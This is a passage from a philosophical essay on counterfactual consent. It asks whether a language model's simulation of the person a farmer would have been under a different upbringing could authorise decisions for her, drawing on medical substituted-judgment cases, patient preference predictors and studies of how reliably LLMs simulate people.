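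The other value is sovereignty, or being the one who decides. Enoch imagines that his daughter, who worries about his health, won't pass him the salt at dinner. He tells her that he understands the risk, but that it is his body and he wants the salt. If she still refuses, she violates his autonomy, even though none of his deep commitments concerns salt. What he would have decided under different conditions doesn't matter, because the decision is his and he has made it. So where sovereignty is at stake, Enoch agrees that hypothetical consent is no consent at all. He thinks this is why hypothetical consent can't make sex permissible when someone has refused, and why a dictatorship is still a dictatorship even if it governs in line with everyone's deep commitments.

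The two values explain what he thinks about five patients who need a transfusion:

| Patient | Is sovereignty at stake? | Is nonalienation at stake? |
|---|---|---|
| Unconscious, would agree | Not in the same way | No |
| Unconscious, would refuse out of fear of needles | Not in the same way | No |
| Unconscious, would refuse on religious grounds | Not in the same way | Yes |
| Conscious, refuses out of fear of needles | Yes | No |
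| Conscious, refuses on religious grounds | Yes | Yes |

Enoch is confident that doctors may treat the patients in the first two rows. He isn't sure about the others, but he thinks treating the Christian Scientist is more problematic than treating the anxious patient, whether or not they are awake.

### What the other Ana's agreement could do

Ana is awake and has refused to sell the farm. If her system sells it anyway, it treats her as Enoch's daughter treats him, except that Ana loses a farm instead of some salt. The decision would still be Ana's even if the woman from the capital agreed wholeheartedly to the sale.

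Even good evidence that Ana herself would agree might not be enough. Enoch takes an example from Japa Pallikkathayil about a colleague who would gladly lend you a book if you asked but would resent your borrowing it without asking. Similarly, Ana might be willing to sell if she got a generous offer, but still be furious to come home from market and find that the system had accepted it for her.

A defender of the simulation could reply that it may be right to restrain the man at the bridge even though he, like Ana, objects. But he objects only because he doesn't know one fact, and nobody can tell him in time. The system can tell Ana this afternoon whatever it knows about the farm's debts. The imagined change is also much smaller in his case. As with Ahmed and his train, it only corrects a mistake that would frustrate what he already wants, whereas another childhood would change what Ana wants.

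Suppose Ana is unconscious after a tractor accident and an offer for the farm expires tonight, so nobody can ask her. On Enoch's account, sovereignty no longer matters in the same way, and the question is mainly whether selling would fit her deep commitments. To answer it, the system should imagine Ana awake. She would refuse because she loves the place, and that refusal would reflect what she actually cares about. The counterfactual Ana from the capital would accept, but her acceptance would express commitments that the actual Ana has never had.

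If atheist doctors had raised Enoch's Christian Scientist, she would probably have welcomed the transfusion, and much the same is true of many patients who refuse treatment because of their religion. If a differently raised self's agreement could make treatment permissible, their refusals would protect very few of them. Conversely, a patient who has agreed to a transfusion might well have refused it if Christian Scientists had raised her, but no doctor would treat that as a refusal.

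Enoch mentions a similar case that Sarah Moss suggested to him. An unconscious patient is deeply committed to Christian Science, but for some reason he would have lost his faith if he had been conscious. Enoch isn't sure what to say about him, but suggests that this may be an instance of what philosophers call masking. A glass packed in foam wouldn't break if you dropped it, but it is still fragile. Similarly, the patient may really have the commitment even though the imagined circumstances would prevent it from showing. If it is unclear whether his agreement would count, there is even less reason to count the agreement of someone who never had the faith.

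An altered background could still be evidence of Ana's deep commitments in one kind of case. Suppose she got lost in the capital for a whole night when she was seven and has been terrified of cities ever since. She hates this fear and often says that without it she would lease out the farm and go to university. An Ana who never got lost would go. The imagined history removes a desire that the actual Ana disowns, much as Enoch's account requires.

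But the operator knows that this is the right event to remove only because Ana has said what she thinks of her fear. If she had said that the night in the capital taught her where she belongs, the operator would be removing something she identifies with. And if she is awake and still refuses to go, sovereignty is at stake, as it is for the conscious patient who fears needles. Enoch isn't sure that doctors may override that patient's refusal even to save his life, and Ana won't die if she stays on the farm.

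### When nobody can ask

Hypothetical consent has a much better claim to authority when people can't speak for themselves. In many countries, when an adult patient loses capacity (the ability to understand and make a decision), a surrogate, usually a relative, has to decide as the patient would have. This standard is called substituted judgment.

*Paediatric Preference Prediction* (Wilkinson, Savulescu and Earp, 2026) separates a "counterfactual question" from a normative claim. The question is what the patient would have decided in the present circumstances if she had had the capacity to decide. The claim is that the ethical choice is the one that matches the answer. Even an accurate answer doesn't establish the normative claim. A historian might work out exactly what Napoleon would have decided about the patient's feeding tube, but the doctors would have no reason to follow Napoleon's decision.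 The normative claim therefore needs a reason why the patient's own hypothetical decision should settle the matter.

Wilkinson and colleagues point out that an adult with capacity has a stake in her own future and hopes that others will respect her wishes if she loses the ability to decide. If she hasn't changed too much by then, those wishes are still relevant to her treatment, so she can plausibly claim a right to decide it in advance.

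The strength of this claim depends on what she did while she could still decide. Funer and Hempeler (2026), in *From inferring preferences to enabling choice*, describe the usual order of standards. Surrogates should follow the wishes the patient expressed while she had capacity, ideally in a written advance directive. If she didn't express any, they should base the decision on her values and past choices. If she never had capacity, or nobody knows anything about her values, they should choose what is best for her.

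Funer and Hempeler use a distinction by Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock to explain why an advance directive takes priority. The patient made a choice when she signed the directive, so it is more than very good evidence of what she would choose. If her family instead guesses her wishes correctly, they may do what she would have wanted, but she hasn't exercised the power that Dworkin's objection concerns.

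Families also often guess wrongly. Wilkinson and colleagues cite a systematic review in which surrogates misidentified patients' end-of-life wishes in a third or more of cases. In another study, surrogates correctly predicted only a little over half the time whether the patient would want to take part in research. Wilkinson and colleagues question whether substituted judgment meaningfully respects a patient's autonomy if it matches her wishes so poorly. These surrogates often knew the patient well and only had to imagine her in a different medical situation, not with a different childhood.

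### Two men who had never been competent

The hardest cases for a sceptic about counterfactual consent involve people who have never been able to consent for themselves. Nobody can ask them, and they have no earlier wishes to consult. If a court still asks what such a person would decide, it seems to give authority to a self who never existed.

Joseph Saikewicz was 67 and had lived in Massachusetts state institutions for more than fifty years. He had a mental age of under three and communicated by gestures and grunts. In 1976, doctors diagnosed him with a form of leukaemia that would soon kill him. Chemotherapy offered a 30 to 50% chance of a remission that would probably last two to thirteen months. It would also make him very ill, and because he couldn't understand the reason for it, staff might have to restrain him. A judge decided against treatment, and the Supreme Judicial Court of Massachusetts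 upheld the decision. Saikewicz died that September. The court published its reasons in 1977, in *Superintendent of Belchertown State School v. Saikewicz*.

The court held that people without capacity have the same right to refuse treatment as everybody else. To apply this right to Saikewicz, it asked what he would decide if he were competent and took his actual incompetence into account. It accepted that most people with his illness choose chemotherapy. But they know why they are suffering and what they hope to gain, whereas he would have experienced only pain and fear.

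This requirement resembles Railton's rule that an adviser should say what she wants for the actual person, not for herself. But it leaves the competent Saikewicz with very little to contribute. Nothing in the actual man's life showed whether a competent version of him would have been stoical or afraid of death, or how much he would have valued another six months. The court could draw only on what chemotherapy would do to the actual Saikewicz. Enoch's reply to the Transitivity Argument doesn't help here, because it depends on a person whose agreement would matter whatever her reasons were, and in this case there are only the reasons.

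To the court's credit, its question stopped it from simply copying what most patients choose. But a judge who asked what was best for Saikewicz would also have had to consider that he couldn't understand his treatment. According to Casebriefs' student summary of *Superintendent of Belchertown State School v. Saikewicz*, the rule of the case is that someone incompetent from birth is not required to receive lifesaving treatment. A court could adopt this rule without imagining a competent Saikewicz.

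New York's highest court, the Court of Appeals, rejected the question four years later, in *In re Storar* (1981). John Storar was 52, had a mental age of about 18 months, and was dying of bladder cancer. He was losing blood, and regular transfusions kept him alive. He disliked them, and his mother, who visited him almost every day, asked the doctors to stop. The lower courts sided with her, but the Court of Appeals ruled after Storar's death that the transfusions should have continued.

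The court considered it unrealistic to ask what Storar would want if he were competent, because he never had been. It cited an expert witness who compared the question to asking whether it would be winter if it snowed all summer. Instead, the court treated him as it would a small child. A parent may not refuse a transfusion that a child needs to survive, even if she acts out of love. The transfusions couldn't cure Storar's cancer, but he would bleed to death without them, and the court compared them to food.

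The same judgment, which case.law's *52 N.Y. 2d* lists as *Eichner v. Dillon*, also dealt with Brother Joseph Fox, an 83-year-old member of a Catholic order who was in a vegetative state on a respirator. He had told other members that he wouldn't want doctors to keep him alive this way. The court allowed the respirator's removal because there was clear and convincing evidence that he had wanted this, but it would not invent wishes for a man who had never been able to form them.

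Chemotherapy and transfusions impose different burdens, so the different outcomes for Saikewicz and Storar don't show which court asked the better question. But a court asking the Massachusetts question could have decided either way for Storar. Some competent people would want a few more months of transfusions and others wouldn't, and nothing about Storar determined which group he would have resembled.

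New York's approach has its own problem. If a court treats every disabled adult as a child whose parents may not refuse lifesaving treatment, it may prolong suffering that no one should have to endure. That is a reason to consider how much the treatment hurts the patient, which a court can do by asking what is best for him. Funer and Hempeler give the same standard for people who were never competent.

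### Predicting the wishes a patient once had

Because surrogates are often wrong, Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a Patient Preference Predictor, which would estimate a patient's wishes from surveys of people similar in age, background and other characteristics. Critics objected that such an estimate ignores the patient's own values. In response, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues proposed a personalized version, the P4, in *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (2024). The P4 would be a language model that developers train further on text by or about the patient, such as her emails, medical records and answers to questionnaires.

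Their example is S, a 26-year-old woman in a persistent vegetative state whose husband and parents disagree about whether she would want doctors to keep feeding her through a tube. Most women her age might not want this, but the P4 might predict from her own writing that she probably would.

This is close to what Ana's system does, because both use a model's output in place of an answer the person can't give. But the case for the P4 depends on respect for the patient's former autonomy. S had values and made decisions before her heart stopped, and the P4 is supposed to help others treat her in line with them. The woman from the capital has never decided anything, so she has no former autonomy to respect, and this justification doesn't apply to her however good the model is.

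Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, doubts that the P4 would help even patients like S. If S once wrote to a friend about feeding tubes, her family should read the message itself, so they can see when she wrote it and judge whether she was joking. If she never wrote anything relevant, the model will fill the gap with patterns from the general population while still sounding like her. Marchegiani therefore proposes a tool that finds relevant statements and shows them word for word. This tool could not help with the woman from the capital, who has never written anything.

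Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026), who support the P4, answer a wide range of its critics in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*. They consider the danger that a model falls back on its general training a technical problem that depends on how developers train it. They admit that nobody can confirm a prediction with a patient who has lost capacity, but suggest testing the P4 on people who can still say what they want, including some who are likely to lose capacity soon. They also cite a prototype, built with other machine-learning methods, whose average accuracy of up to 70.6% roughly matches or exceeds typical estimates for human surrogates.

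Earp and colleagues' reply to Ben Schwan matters more for consent. Schwan asks whether the P4 should predict the choice the patient would actually make or the one that best fits her values. Earp and colleagues prefer the second. If she would have refused an injection only because of a morbid fear of needles, they don't think the P4 should recommend withholding it. Their answer is very close to Enoch's view of the anxious patient. It also means that the P4 doesn't always predict consent, since it could support an injection she would have refused.

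Even if the P4 may set aside the choice a patient would have made, the values that take priority over her fear of needles are her own, from the time when she was last autonomous. The P4's proponents don't propose replacing them with the values she would have had in another family. Their proposal therefore gives little support to the argument that Ana's system may set aside her choice by consulting a self with better values.

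### Asking the adult a child will become

Most children will one day have the capacity they now lack. Wilkinson and colleagues consider whether a paediatric version of the P4 should predict what a child will want as an adult. This version, which they call the P5, doesn't exist yet. They begin with Hannah, who is 12. Chemotherapy for leukaemia damaged her heart, and her doctors think she will probably die within months without a transplant. She refuses it and wants to go home. The case is based on Hannah Jones, who later changed her mind, had the transplant, and said at 18 that she was glad.

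It isn't obvious what would have followed if a P5 had predicted this. The three authors distinguish two questions about the adult Hannah. The counterfactual question here is what she would decide if she could come back from the future and choose for the child. The endorsement question is whether she will be glad of the decision or regret it. The answers may differ, because a treatment, like an upbringing, can give a person the preferences that lead her to approve of it.

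Neither answer gives the adult Hannah authority over the child. Wilkinson and colleagues argue that a future self doesn't exist yet and can't have a right to decide for her past self. They think it would be incoherent to overrule Hannah on the authority of an adult who will exist only if someone overrules her. The woman from the capital has an even weaker claim, because Ana will never become her. Hannah, if she survives, will become the adult whose wishes the P5 predicts and live with the result of the transplant.

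Capacity also matters. If Hannah can decide as well as an adult, many people would say she has a "right to be wrong", so her doctors should respect her refusal even if they were certain she would regret it. The three authors acknowledge another view, that autonomy counts for less in adolescents and the prediction could help justify treating her against her will. That view wouldn't apply to Ana, who is an adult with capacity. A less controversial use of the P5 would be to tell Hannah what it predicts and let her think it over.

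Wilkinson and colleagues think that, for children who can't yet decide for themselves, predicted preferences should serve as evidence to help adults judge what is best for the child. A P4 that was right 80% of the time could be worth using for adult patients, because the aim is to match the patient's wishes and surrogates predict those less accurately. Doctors and parents don't currently try to match a child's future wishes, so it is hard to say whether an 80% accurate prediction of those wishes would be better than their own judgement of the child's interests. They would also have to decide, without help from the prediction, whether the child's predicted wishes at 18 or at 50 should count.

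The three authors reach a firmer conclusion about children who will never have capacity, whose position is like that of Saikewicz and Storar. A P5 could estimate what such a child would want as a competent adult by looking at other children of the same age and background. But nobody could check the estimate with the child, or with adults who were once in the child's position, because by definition there are none. A serious disability also probably affects what a person comes to value, so the other children may not be comparable. And following the prediction wouldn't respect the child's future autonomy, because the child won't have any. They conclude that predicting preferences is likely to be inappropriate here, and that decisions should depend on the child's best interests, which partly include what the child wants now.

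They do suggest a more modest prediction. Suppose a boy with a moderate cognitive impairment doesn't want an operation. A model could try to predict whether he will later regret not having had it, while still having the same impairment. The authors say such a preference would differ in kind from an autonomous one. But it would at least belong to someone who is going to exist, and his family could ask him about it.

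## Does a language model show the person one would have been?

The boy in the last example will grow up, and his family can then ask him what he thinks, but nobody can ask the woman from the capital. Ana's system relies entirely on a language model's account of what that woman wants, and the arguments so far have mostly assumed that this account is correct.

If a language model reports what the typical woman raised in the capital by teachers wants, it hasn't shown what Ana would have wanted if she had grown up that way. A survey could establish what these women want, and most of them probably wouldn't keep a farm. But Ana isn't typical even of farm children. Most of the children she grew up with have left the district, and she has turned down two offers for the land. Whatever made her so stubborn might have made her an unusual city woman too.

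### Ana's own score

The computer scientist Judea Pearl set out a standard method for answering questions about one person. It starts from a causal model, whose parts Kasirzadeh and Smart (2021) describe in *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning*. Background variables stand for whatever the model takes as given. Other variables can influence one another, and a set of equations specifies how. Pearl's method then has three steps:

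1. Infer the individual's own background traits from what is known about her.
2. Change the one fact in question and leave those traits alone.
3. Use the equations again to predict the result.

Suppose the strength of someone's wish to sell a family farm is Y = 3E + U. E is 1 for people who grew up in a city and 0 for everyone else. U is personal disposition, which covers everything else that affects this wish and averages 0 across the population. People want to sell the farm if Y is positive and keep it if Y is negative.

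Ana grew up on the farm, so her E is 0. She badly wants to keep it, so her Y is −4. The first step solves −4 = 3 × 0 + U, which gives U = −4. The second step changes E to 1. The third step calculates Y = 3 × 1 − 4 = −1. Ana would therefore have kept the farm even after a city childhood, though with less conviction. The average city-raised person has a U of 0, so their Y is 3 and they sell.

The two answers differ because of the first step, which needs information about Ana. If that information is imprecise, the step can support only a probability. Suppose that U is spread evenly from −6 to 6 across people, and that the system knows Ana wants to keep the farm but not how strongly. Her U could then be anything from −6 to 0. She would keep the farm after a city childhood if her U is below −3, so the chance is 50%. Among city-raised people in general, only 25% would keep it.

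All of this assumes that a city childhood would have left Ana's disposition unchanged, which is hard to believe if her disposition includes a love of animals and a dislike of crowds. Say she was born with a temperament worth −1 and farm life gave her the other −3. After a city childhood she would have only the −1, so her Y would be 3 − 1 = 2 and she would sell. If she was born with −3.5 and farm life added only −0.5, her Y would be −0.5 and she would keep the farm. The actual Ana scores −4 in both cases, so we can't tell from her score which is right. She might also have formed new attachments in the city.

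Kasirzadeh and Smart doubt that the second step always makes sense. They discuss a proposed test of whether an algorithm, such as one used in law school admissions, treats people fairly. The test is to work out what the algorithm would have predicted about an applicant if her race had been different and nothing else about her had changed. They argue that this can require an incoherent theory of what race is, because it may not be possible to change a person's race alone.

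A city childhood is easier to make sense of, since families do move. But having teachers for parents would also have changed Ana's social class, her family's friends and what people expected of her, and E stands for all of these at once.

### What else changes when the prompt changes?

In the original prompt, Ana grew up in the capital and both her parents were teachers. The prompt contains nothing about the actual Ana except her name, so a model cannot infer her disposition. At best, it can give something like the typical woman's answer, a score of 3.

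The operator can add Ana's letters to the prompt, but a woman who grew up on a farm wrote them. A model that treats the whole prompt as a description of one woman has to produce someone who grew up in the city and still writes lovingly about lambs. In the toy model, this woman scores −4 despite her city childhood, so −4 = 3 + U and her U is −7, which makes her more devoted to farming than Ana is.

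| Question | U | Y | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| What does the average city-raised woman want? | 0 | 3 | Sell |
| What does a city-raised woman want if she writes like Ana? | −7 | −4 | Keep |
| What would Ana have wanted after a city childhood? | −4 | −1 | Keep |

The first two answers come from conditioning, which means selecting the people who fit a description and reporting what they are like. The third comes from keeping the same person and changing a fact about her. A prompt with Ana's letters happens to produce the right decision here, but the answer describes the wrong woman and expresses far too much conviction.

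Conditioning can also mislead people about groups. The average city-raised person scores 3 only if disposition is unrelated to where people grow up. Suppose that parents who care little for land are more likely to move to the city, and that their children take after them. City-raised people might then have an average U of 2 and an average Y of 5. Moving randomly chosen farm children to the city would still raise their scores by only 3. Researchers call this problem confounding. A model that learned about city people from what they write would have the same problem.

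Changing one detail in a prompt can change what a language model assumes about others, even when that detail is only a price. Gui and Toubia (2023), in *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior*, asked GPT-4o mini to play a shopper looking at one of 40 grocery products, at prices from zero to twice the usual one. They meant to vary only the price, but when they asked the model to fill in other details, raising the price also raised what the shopper had paid last time and the price of a competing product, and lengthened the product's shelf life.

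Gui and Toubia also surveyed about 1,000 Americans, who became less willing to buy as prices rose. The simulated shoppers were most willing to buy at middling prices and less willing at low ones. In ordinary life, a price carries information about the shop and the product, and the model seems to have used that information.

They argue that the underlying problem is ambiguity. "The product costs $5" could mean that someone has set the price to $5 or that it happens to be $5. These meanings call for different predictions, so even a perfect model would get one of them wrong if the prompt is ambiguous. "She grew up in the capital" has the same problem. If Ana happened to grow up there, she probably comes from a family that never wanted land, but if she grew up there because her father hurt his back when she was six and had to find other work, she comes from the family she actually has.

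Adding details to the prompt helps only up to a point. When Gui and Toubia gave the simulated shoppers ages, incomes and other traits, their choices became more realistic. But when the prompt also fixed the price of a competing drink, the simulated shoppers bought Coca-Cola whenever it cost no more than its rival and refused it whenever it cost more. Real shoppers don't compare prices so closely. In another test, Gui and Toubia described real survey participants to the model and gradually increased the number of facts from 14 to 30. The predictions improved at first and then got worse. Likewise, a prompt that mentions Ana's fear of debt could make the simulated Ana give that fear too much weight.

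They had more success when they told the model that the price was random and asked it to act as an expert predicting a customer's answer instead of playing the customer. The average error fell for every model they tested, by between 1% and more than 60%. Since they made both changes at once, it is hard to tell how much each contributed.

Ana's operator could do something similar by describing her actual life, stating what changes and why, and asking the model for a prediction. This would probably be an improvement, but the model would then be giving an opinion about Ana, as a neighbour might, instead of speaking as a simulated Ana.

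### Has the model swapped her for someone else?

The same problem appears in longer conversations. In *The Illusion of Intervention*, Lin, Yun and colleagues (2026) imagine two copies of a simulated 30-year-old man who talk to different health coaches. One coach asks technical questions about training, so the model may make the first copy a serious athlete. The other talks about exercise in general terms, so the model may make the second copy less active. Lin and colleagues call this change in the simulated person user drift. If the second copy is more satisfied, he may have had the better coach, or the model may have made him easier to please.

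To detect this drift, Lin and colleagues ask about things the experiment couldn't have changed. A leading statement at the start of a survey doesn't change anyone's race or citizenship. If the simulated respondents' race depends on which statement they read, the model has replaced some of them with other people. Lin and colleagues tested several models on opinion surveys and on conversations about books and films, mostly with 100 personas and 30 trials for each. They found substantial drift in most cases.

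They think models drift because they are good at inferring a whole person from a few clues, so a more capable model might drift more. Their evidence is mixed. The two smallest and oldest models hardly drifted in the conversations about films, but one of them drifted by far the most in the surveys.

Adding details to the personas often reduced drift. But region, income, education and marital status, which are probably among the first facts an operator would think of adding, initially made it worse in several models. Answers to questions closely related to the topic worked better.

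Ana's operator could use the test by simulating her once with the farm childhood and once with the capital, then asking each simulated self what colour her eyes are and where her grandmother was born. If the answers differ, the model has replaced Ana with someone else, but he learns very little if they match, because eye colour has nothing to do with how anyone feels about land.

A good test question has to reveal the traits that affect the wish to sell and ask about something the altered background can't change. Lin and colleagues could ask about political party because reading one sentence shouldn't change it. A childhood in the capital might well change Ana's politics, along with most other signs of whether she is still the same sort of person.

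### Is it only continuing the text?

Some people in online forums take the worry about fabricated text further and say that a model trained only to predict text doesn't work out what anyone would have wanted. Text in which a woman describes the life she never had probably comes from a novel, and a better model will only assign a higher probability to the text being fiction.

One reply is that this kind of description would make people look unimpressive too. Ana is made of molecules that obey the laws of physics, and she still has goals. Similarly, a model that predicts text may have absorbed what millions of writers know about how childhoods affect people. The objectors answer that a perfect simulation of Ana's molecules would do whatever Ana does, but a perfect prediction of what people write about lives they never led would include their mistakes and their happy endings.

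Another reply is that plenty of text is reliable. Most online proofs that there are infinitely many primes are sound, and many people from the capital have written honestly about their lives. This is a good reply for questions about typical city women, but it doesn't help much with the counterfactual Ana, since anything written about her could only be guesswork.

In the doctoral dissertation *User Simulation via Language Models*, Kang (2026) blames many of the reported failures on asking chatbots to play a role. Kang argues that training chatbots to be good assistants suppresses much of the variety and ambiguity of real people's speech. A model trained only to predict text keeps more of both. Kang gives such models long first-person life stories, which the models themselves write in response to requests like "Tell me about yourself".

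The models matched the spread of opinions in American surveys more closely with these stories than with other persona descriptions. They also reproduced the exaggerated beliefs that Democrats and Republicans have about how the other side sees them. So an operator might do better to describe Ana's childhood in the capital over several pages than in one line. A long story can also explain why the family moved, which would remove some of the ambiguity that worries Gui and Toubia. But Kang's evidence is about populations. If a model invents the story, Ana's simulated self may become more convincing without becoming more accurate.

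### How accurate are the simulations?

*LLM-based Human Simulations Have Not Yet Been Reliable* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reviews simulations of people in social, economic, policy and psychological research and reaches the conclusion in its title. Some later results are more encouraging, but it matters whether a study tests a model on populations, actual individuals or the people those individuals would have been.

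*Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs* (Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues, 2026) is the study closest to Ana's subject. American participants read pairs of short life stories, which described someone's work, family, income and death, and said which life they would prefer for themselves. The researchers also had GPT-5.4 choose between the same pairs. The analysis covers 29,748 choices by 2,907 people. The researchers ran the model before publishing the survey, so its training data couldn't have included the published results.

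Two people's choices between the same pair of stories correlated at 0.22. A person's choice and the model's correlated at 0.33, or 0.36 if the model reasoned before answering. The model's choice therefore predicts a stranger's choice of life better than another stranger's choice does.

This is an impressive result about a population. Noise in people's answers partly explains it. When participants saw the same pair again about four weeks later, they made the same choice only 74% of the time. The model was steadier and usually sided with the majority. Abdel Haq and colleagues estimate that it correctly identifies what most people truly prefer in 86 to 92% of pairs. But they also estimate that on average one person in five truly prefers the other life, and siding with the majority gets that person's preference wrong.

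The researchers tried to make GPT-5.4's answers more personal by telling it each participant's age, gender, marital status and number of children. In another version, they added each participant's answers to eight questions about such things as work, money and risk. Neither version helped much. In terms of the toy model, GPT-5.4 was good at estimating what people generally want but learned little about U from this information. The researchers say they can't establish whether a model can reveal the preferences of specific individuals.

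A person's other attitudes may be better clues. In *Can Large Language Models Predict Associations Among Human Attitudes?*, Ma and Powell found that GPT-4o could reproduce the correlations between people's attitudes, even on dissimilar topics. Pearl's first step, inferring someone's disposition from other facts about her, needs this kind of knowledge. But knowing how attitudes correlate among actual people is not enough to tell which of Ana's would have survived a different childhood.

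Kozlowski, Kwon and Evans (2024), in *In Silico Sociology*, tested whether GPT-3 could predict how liberals and conservatives would react to the COVID-19 pandemic, which began after the model's training text ended in October 2019. They wrote prompts in the voice of a committed liberal or conservative, mentioned the new virus, and let the model finish sentences about masks, vaccines and lockdowns. They collected 179,000 completions and compared the differences between the two sides with those in surveys of Americans. The model got the direction of the difference right in 84% of cases. Its errors included proof-of-vaccination requirements for flying or entering a bar, which the simulated conservatives favoured more than the simulated liberals did.

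This resembles a counterfactual, because the simulated people faced a situation that nobody in the training text had faced. But the study tested predictions about populations rather than individuals, and it counted a prediction as correct if it got the direction of a difference right, whatever the size. Kozlowski and colleagues point out that nobody knows what Americans would have said about such a virus in 2019, so they had to compare the model's answers with what people said later, after politicians had taken sides.

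For Ana, it especially matters whether a model can predict how much a change affects people. Li and Ji (2026) studied this in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, using experiments in which researchers had tried to influence people's views and behaviour on climate change. The largest had 59,508 participants in 62 countries. Three models received profiles of the participants and predicted each one's answers on a scale from 0 to 100.

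In predictions about actual individuals, the models' average error was 24 to 26 points, close to the 23 or 24 points of two ordinary statistical methods. But when Li and Ji used the same answers to estimate how much the interventions changed people on average, the models were off by about 9 points and the statistical methods by a little over 4. Showing the models examples of similar respondents made their individual predictions more accurate, but it made their estimates of the effects worse in eight of nine comparisons.

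A language model could therefore produce a believable farm woman and a believable city woman and still be wrong about how much growing up in the city changes a person. In the toy model, this error would be a wrong number in place of the 3.

The simulated participants were also too consistent. Belief in climate change had a correlation of only 0.11 with environmental action among the real participants, compared with 0.39 among those simulated by one of the models, and a different prompt raised that to 0.75. So if the simulated Ana says she cares about education, she may be more willing to give up a farm for it than a real woman with the same values. Li and Ji used small models that were already old (GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and Claude 3 Haiku), so newer ones may well make smaller errors.

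Gui and Toubia cite two other studies with similar results. Toubia and others (2025) found that simulations predicted individuals' answers accurately across 11 experiments in behavioural economics, but reproduced only about half of the average effects. Hewitt and others (2024) had GPT-4 predict the results of 70 American studies. Its predictions correlated strongly with the actual effects (0.85) but were systematically too large. A model with this weakness might correctly predict that a city childhood makes people more willing to sell, but exaggerate the change enough to predict that Ana would sell the farm when she would have kept it.

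Some simulations fail even tests that don't compare them with real people. In *Should You Use LLMs to Simulate Opinions?*, Neumann, De-Arteaga and Fazelpour (2026) asked models to rate how harmful various claims are from the point of view of men, women and people on average. If men rate a claim 2 and women rate it 4, the average rating can't be 5. Only 12 of the 96 combinations of model, topic and prompt passed a test that required the average to fall between the two groups' ratings for 80% of the claims. None of the nine models passed all of the study's checks.

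These checks also concern groups, but they are easy to run and an operator could adapt them to individuals. In her keenness to sell, an Ana who moved to the capital at twelve should usually fall between one who moved at six and one who never moved. If she is keener than either, the simulation has probably gone wrong.

### Checking a childhood that never happened

None of these studies tests what an actual person would have wanted after a different childhood, and no study could do so directly, because each person has only one childhood. The operator can collect more of Ana's letters and interview her for a week, but everything he learns will come from the life she had.

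Experiments on other people can't settle the matter either. Suppose researchers moved a thousand randomly chosen farm children to the city, and this raised the wish to sell by 3 points on average. The move might have raised everyone's score by 3, in which case Ana's would go from −4 to −1 and she would keep the farm. But the average would be the same if the move raised half the children's scores by 6 and left the others unchanged. Ana's score would then be either −4 or 2, and at 2 she would sell. Comparing the full range of scores in the two places might rule out some possibilities, but no child would have a score for both.

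Still, researchers can check whether a model is right about people whose histories resemble Ana's. None of the studies above did this, but researchers could use at least three kinds of evidence.

Adoption studies could measure the average effect of an upbringing. If an agency places children in homes more or less by chance, researchers can compare those who grew up with teachers in the city and those who grew up with farmers. Any systematic difference would come from the homes, not the birth parents. If a model predicted this difference, it would show that the model can separate the effect of a city childhood from the traits of the families who usually live there. But agencies often choose homes with the child in mind, so researchers would need cases in which chance played a large part.

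Identical twins raised apart would allow something closer to an individual test. Researchers could give a model one twin's letters and a description of the other's upbringing, ask what the other twin wants, and then repeat the question without the letters. If the letters improved the prediction, the model would have picked up something about the letter writer that her twin shares despite a different childhood. If they made no difference, the model would probably be describing a typical person with the second twin's upbringing. Such twins are rare. Each also has her own accidents and friendships, so even an excellent model would sometimes be wrong.

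Migration studies fit the history in which Ana's family moves when she is six. Two sisters who moved from a farm to the city at four and fourteen have the same parents, but the younger spent much more of her childhood in the city. A model could predict how much the sisters differ, and researchers could compare its prediction with what each sister says when she reaches the same age. The researchers would have to allow for other explanations. For example, the family might have moved because it lost its farm, and this loss could affect a girl of fourteen much more than a girl of four.

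In all three cases, the model would have to make its predictions before anyone published the results, as in the study by Abdel Haq and colleagues. Otherwise it might only repeat results from its training data.

Even if a model passed every one of these tests, nobody could confirm its answer about Ana, but that is not a good enough reason to ignore the answer. If Ana takes an aspirin and her headache goes away, she can't check whether it would have gone away anyway, but she can reasonably credit the aspirin because trials on many other people have shown that it works.

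No comparable trials support Ana's system. Such trials would justify a statement like "about six in ten women like you would have wanted to sell after growing up in the city". They would not show that Ana is one of the six, which the simulated Ana implies by saying she would sell.

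## Can whoever runs the simulator choose the answer?

Suppose the operator is a company that wants to buy Ana's farm. It first simulates an Ana whose district paid for girls to board in town. This Ana finishes school, comes home and refuses to sell. The company can't change what the actual Ana wants, but it can change the simulation, and it has at least eight choices to work with:

1. Which part of the past to change. It can leave the boarding school out and move her whole family to the capital.
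2. What to put in its place. It can give her a cheerful flat full of books. In a damp flat, with parents who talked every evening about the land they gave up, she might have wanted to buy the farm back.
3. What to hold fixed. It can keep the farm's debts in the story and leave out Ana's gift with animals.
4. Which model to use. If one model's Ana keeps the farm and another model's Ana sells it, the company can pick the model that sells.
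5. How to word the prompt. "Would you part with your family's land?" and "Would you turn land you never use into money for your studies?" can describe the same sale.
6. How many times to run it. A model's answers usually vary from run to run. If the simulated Ana sells in 40% of runs, there is only about a 2% chance that most of 100 runs will favour selling, so the company does better to run it once.
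7. Which question to ask. It can ask whether she is glad that she went to university and present her "yes" as support for the sale.
8. When to stop. It can keep changing things until she agrees to sell.

The company could defend almost any one of these choices on its own, and it never has to falsify an answer. It can truthfully tell Ana that a simulation of her with a better education wanted to sell.

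Part of this control comes from choosing the counterfactual, which the company could do even if the simulator always showed exactly what the counterfactual self would say. The rest comes from flaws in the simulator, such as answers that depend on the wording of the prompt. Better models may reduce these flaws, but they would also let the company find out more reliably which childhood leads to a sale.

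### Approving of the upbringing one had

People tend to approve of the way of life they grew up with. A woman who is glad she grew up among books in the capital will probably think a similar life would be good for Ana, so an operator who chooses the woman's upbringing has largely chosen her verdict.

Adults adapt in a similar way. *Nudging for changing selves* (Pettigrew 2022) cites evidence that people who emigrate tend to take on some of the values of their new country. Even a default can have this effect. *Nudging and the problem of context dependent preferences* (Collins 2018) quotes an example from the legal scholar Cass Sunstein. Mary prefers a cheap health plan with limited cover after being automatically enrolled in it, but in a parallel world where she is enrolled in an expensive plan, she prefers that one. Asking Mary which plan she likes won't show which is better for her, because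 whoever enrolled her also determined her answer.

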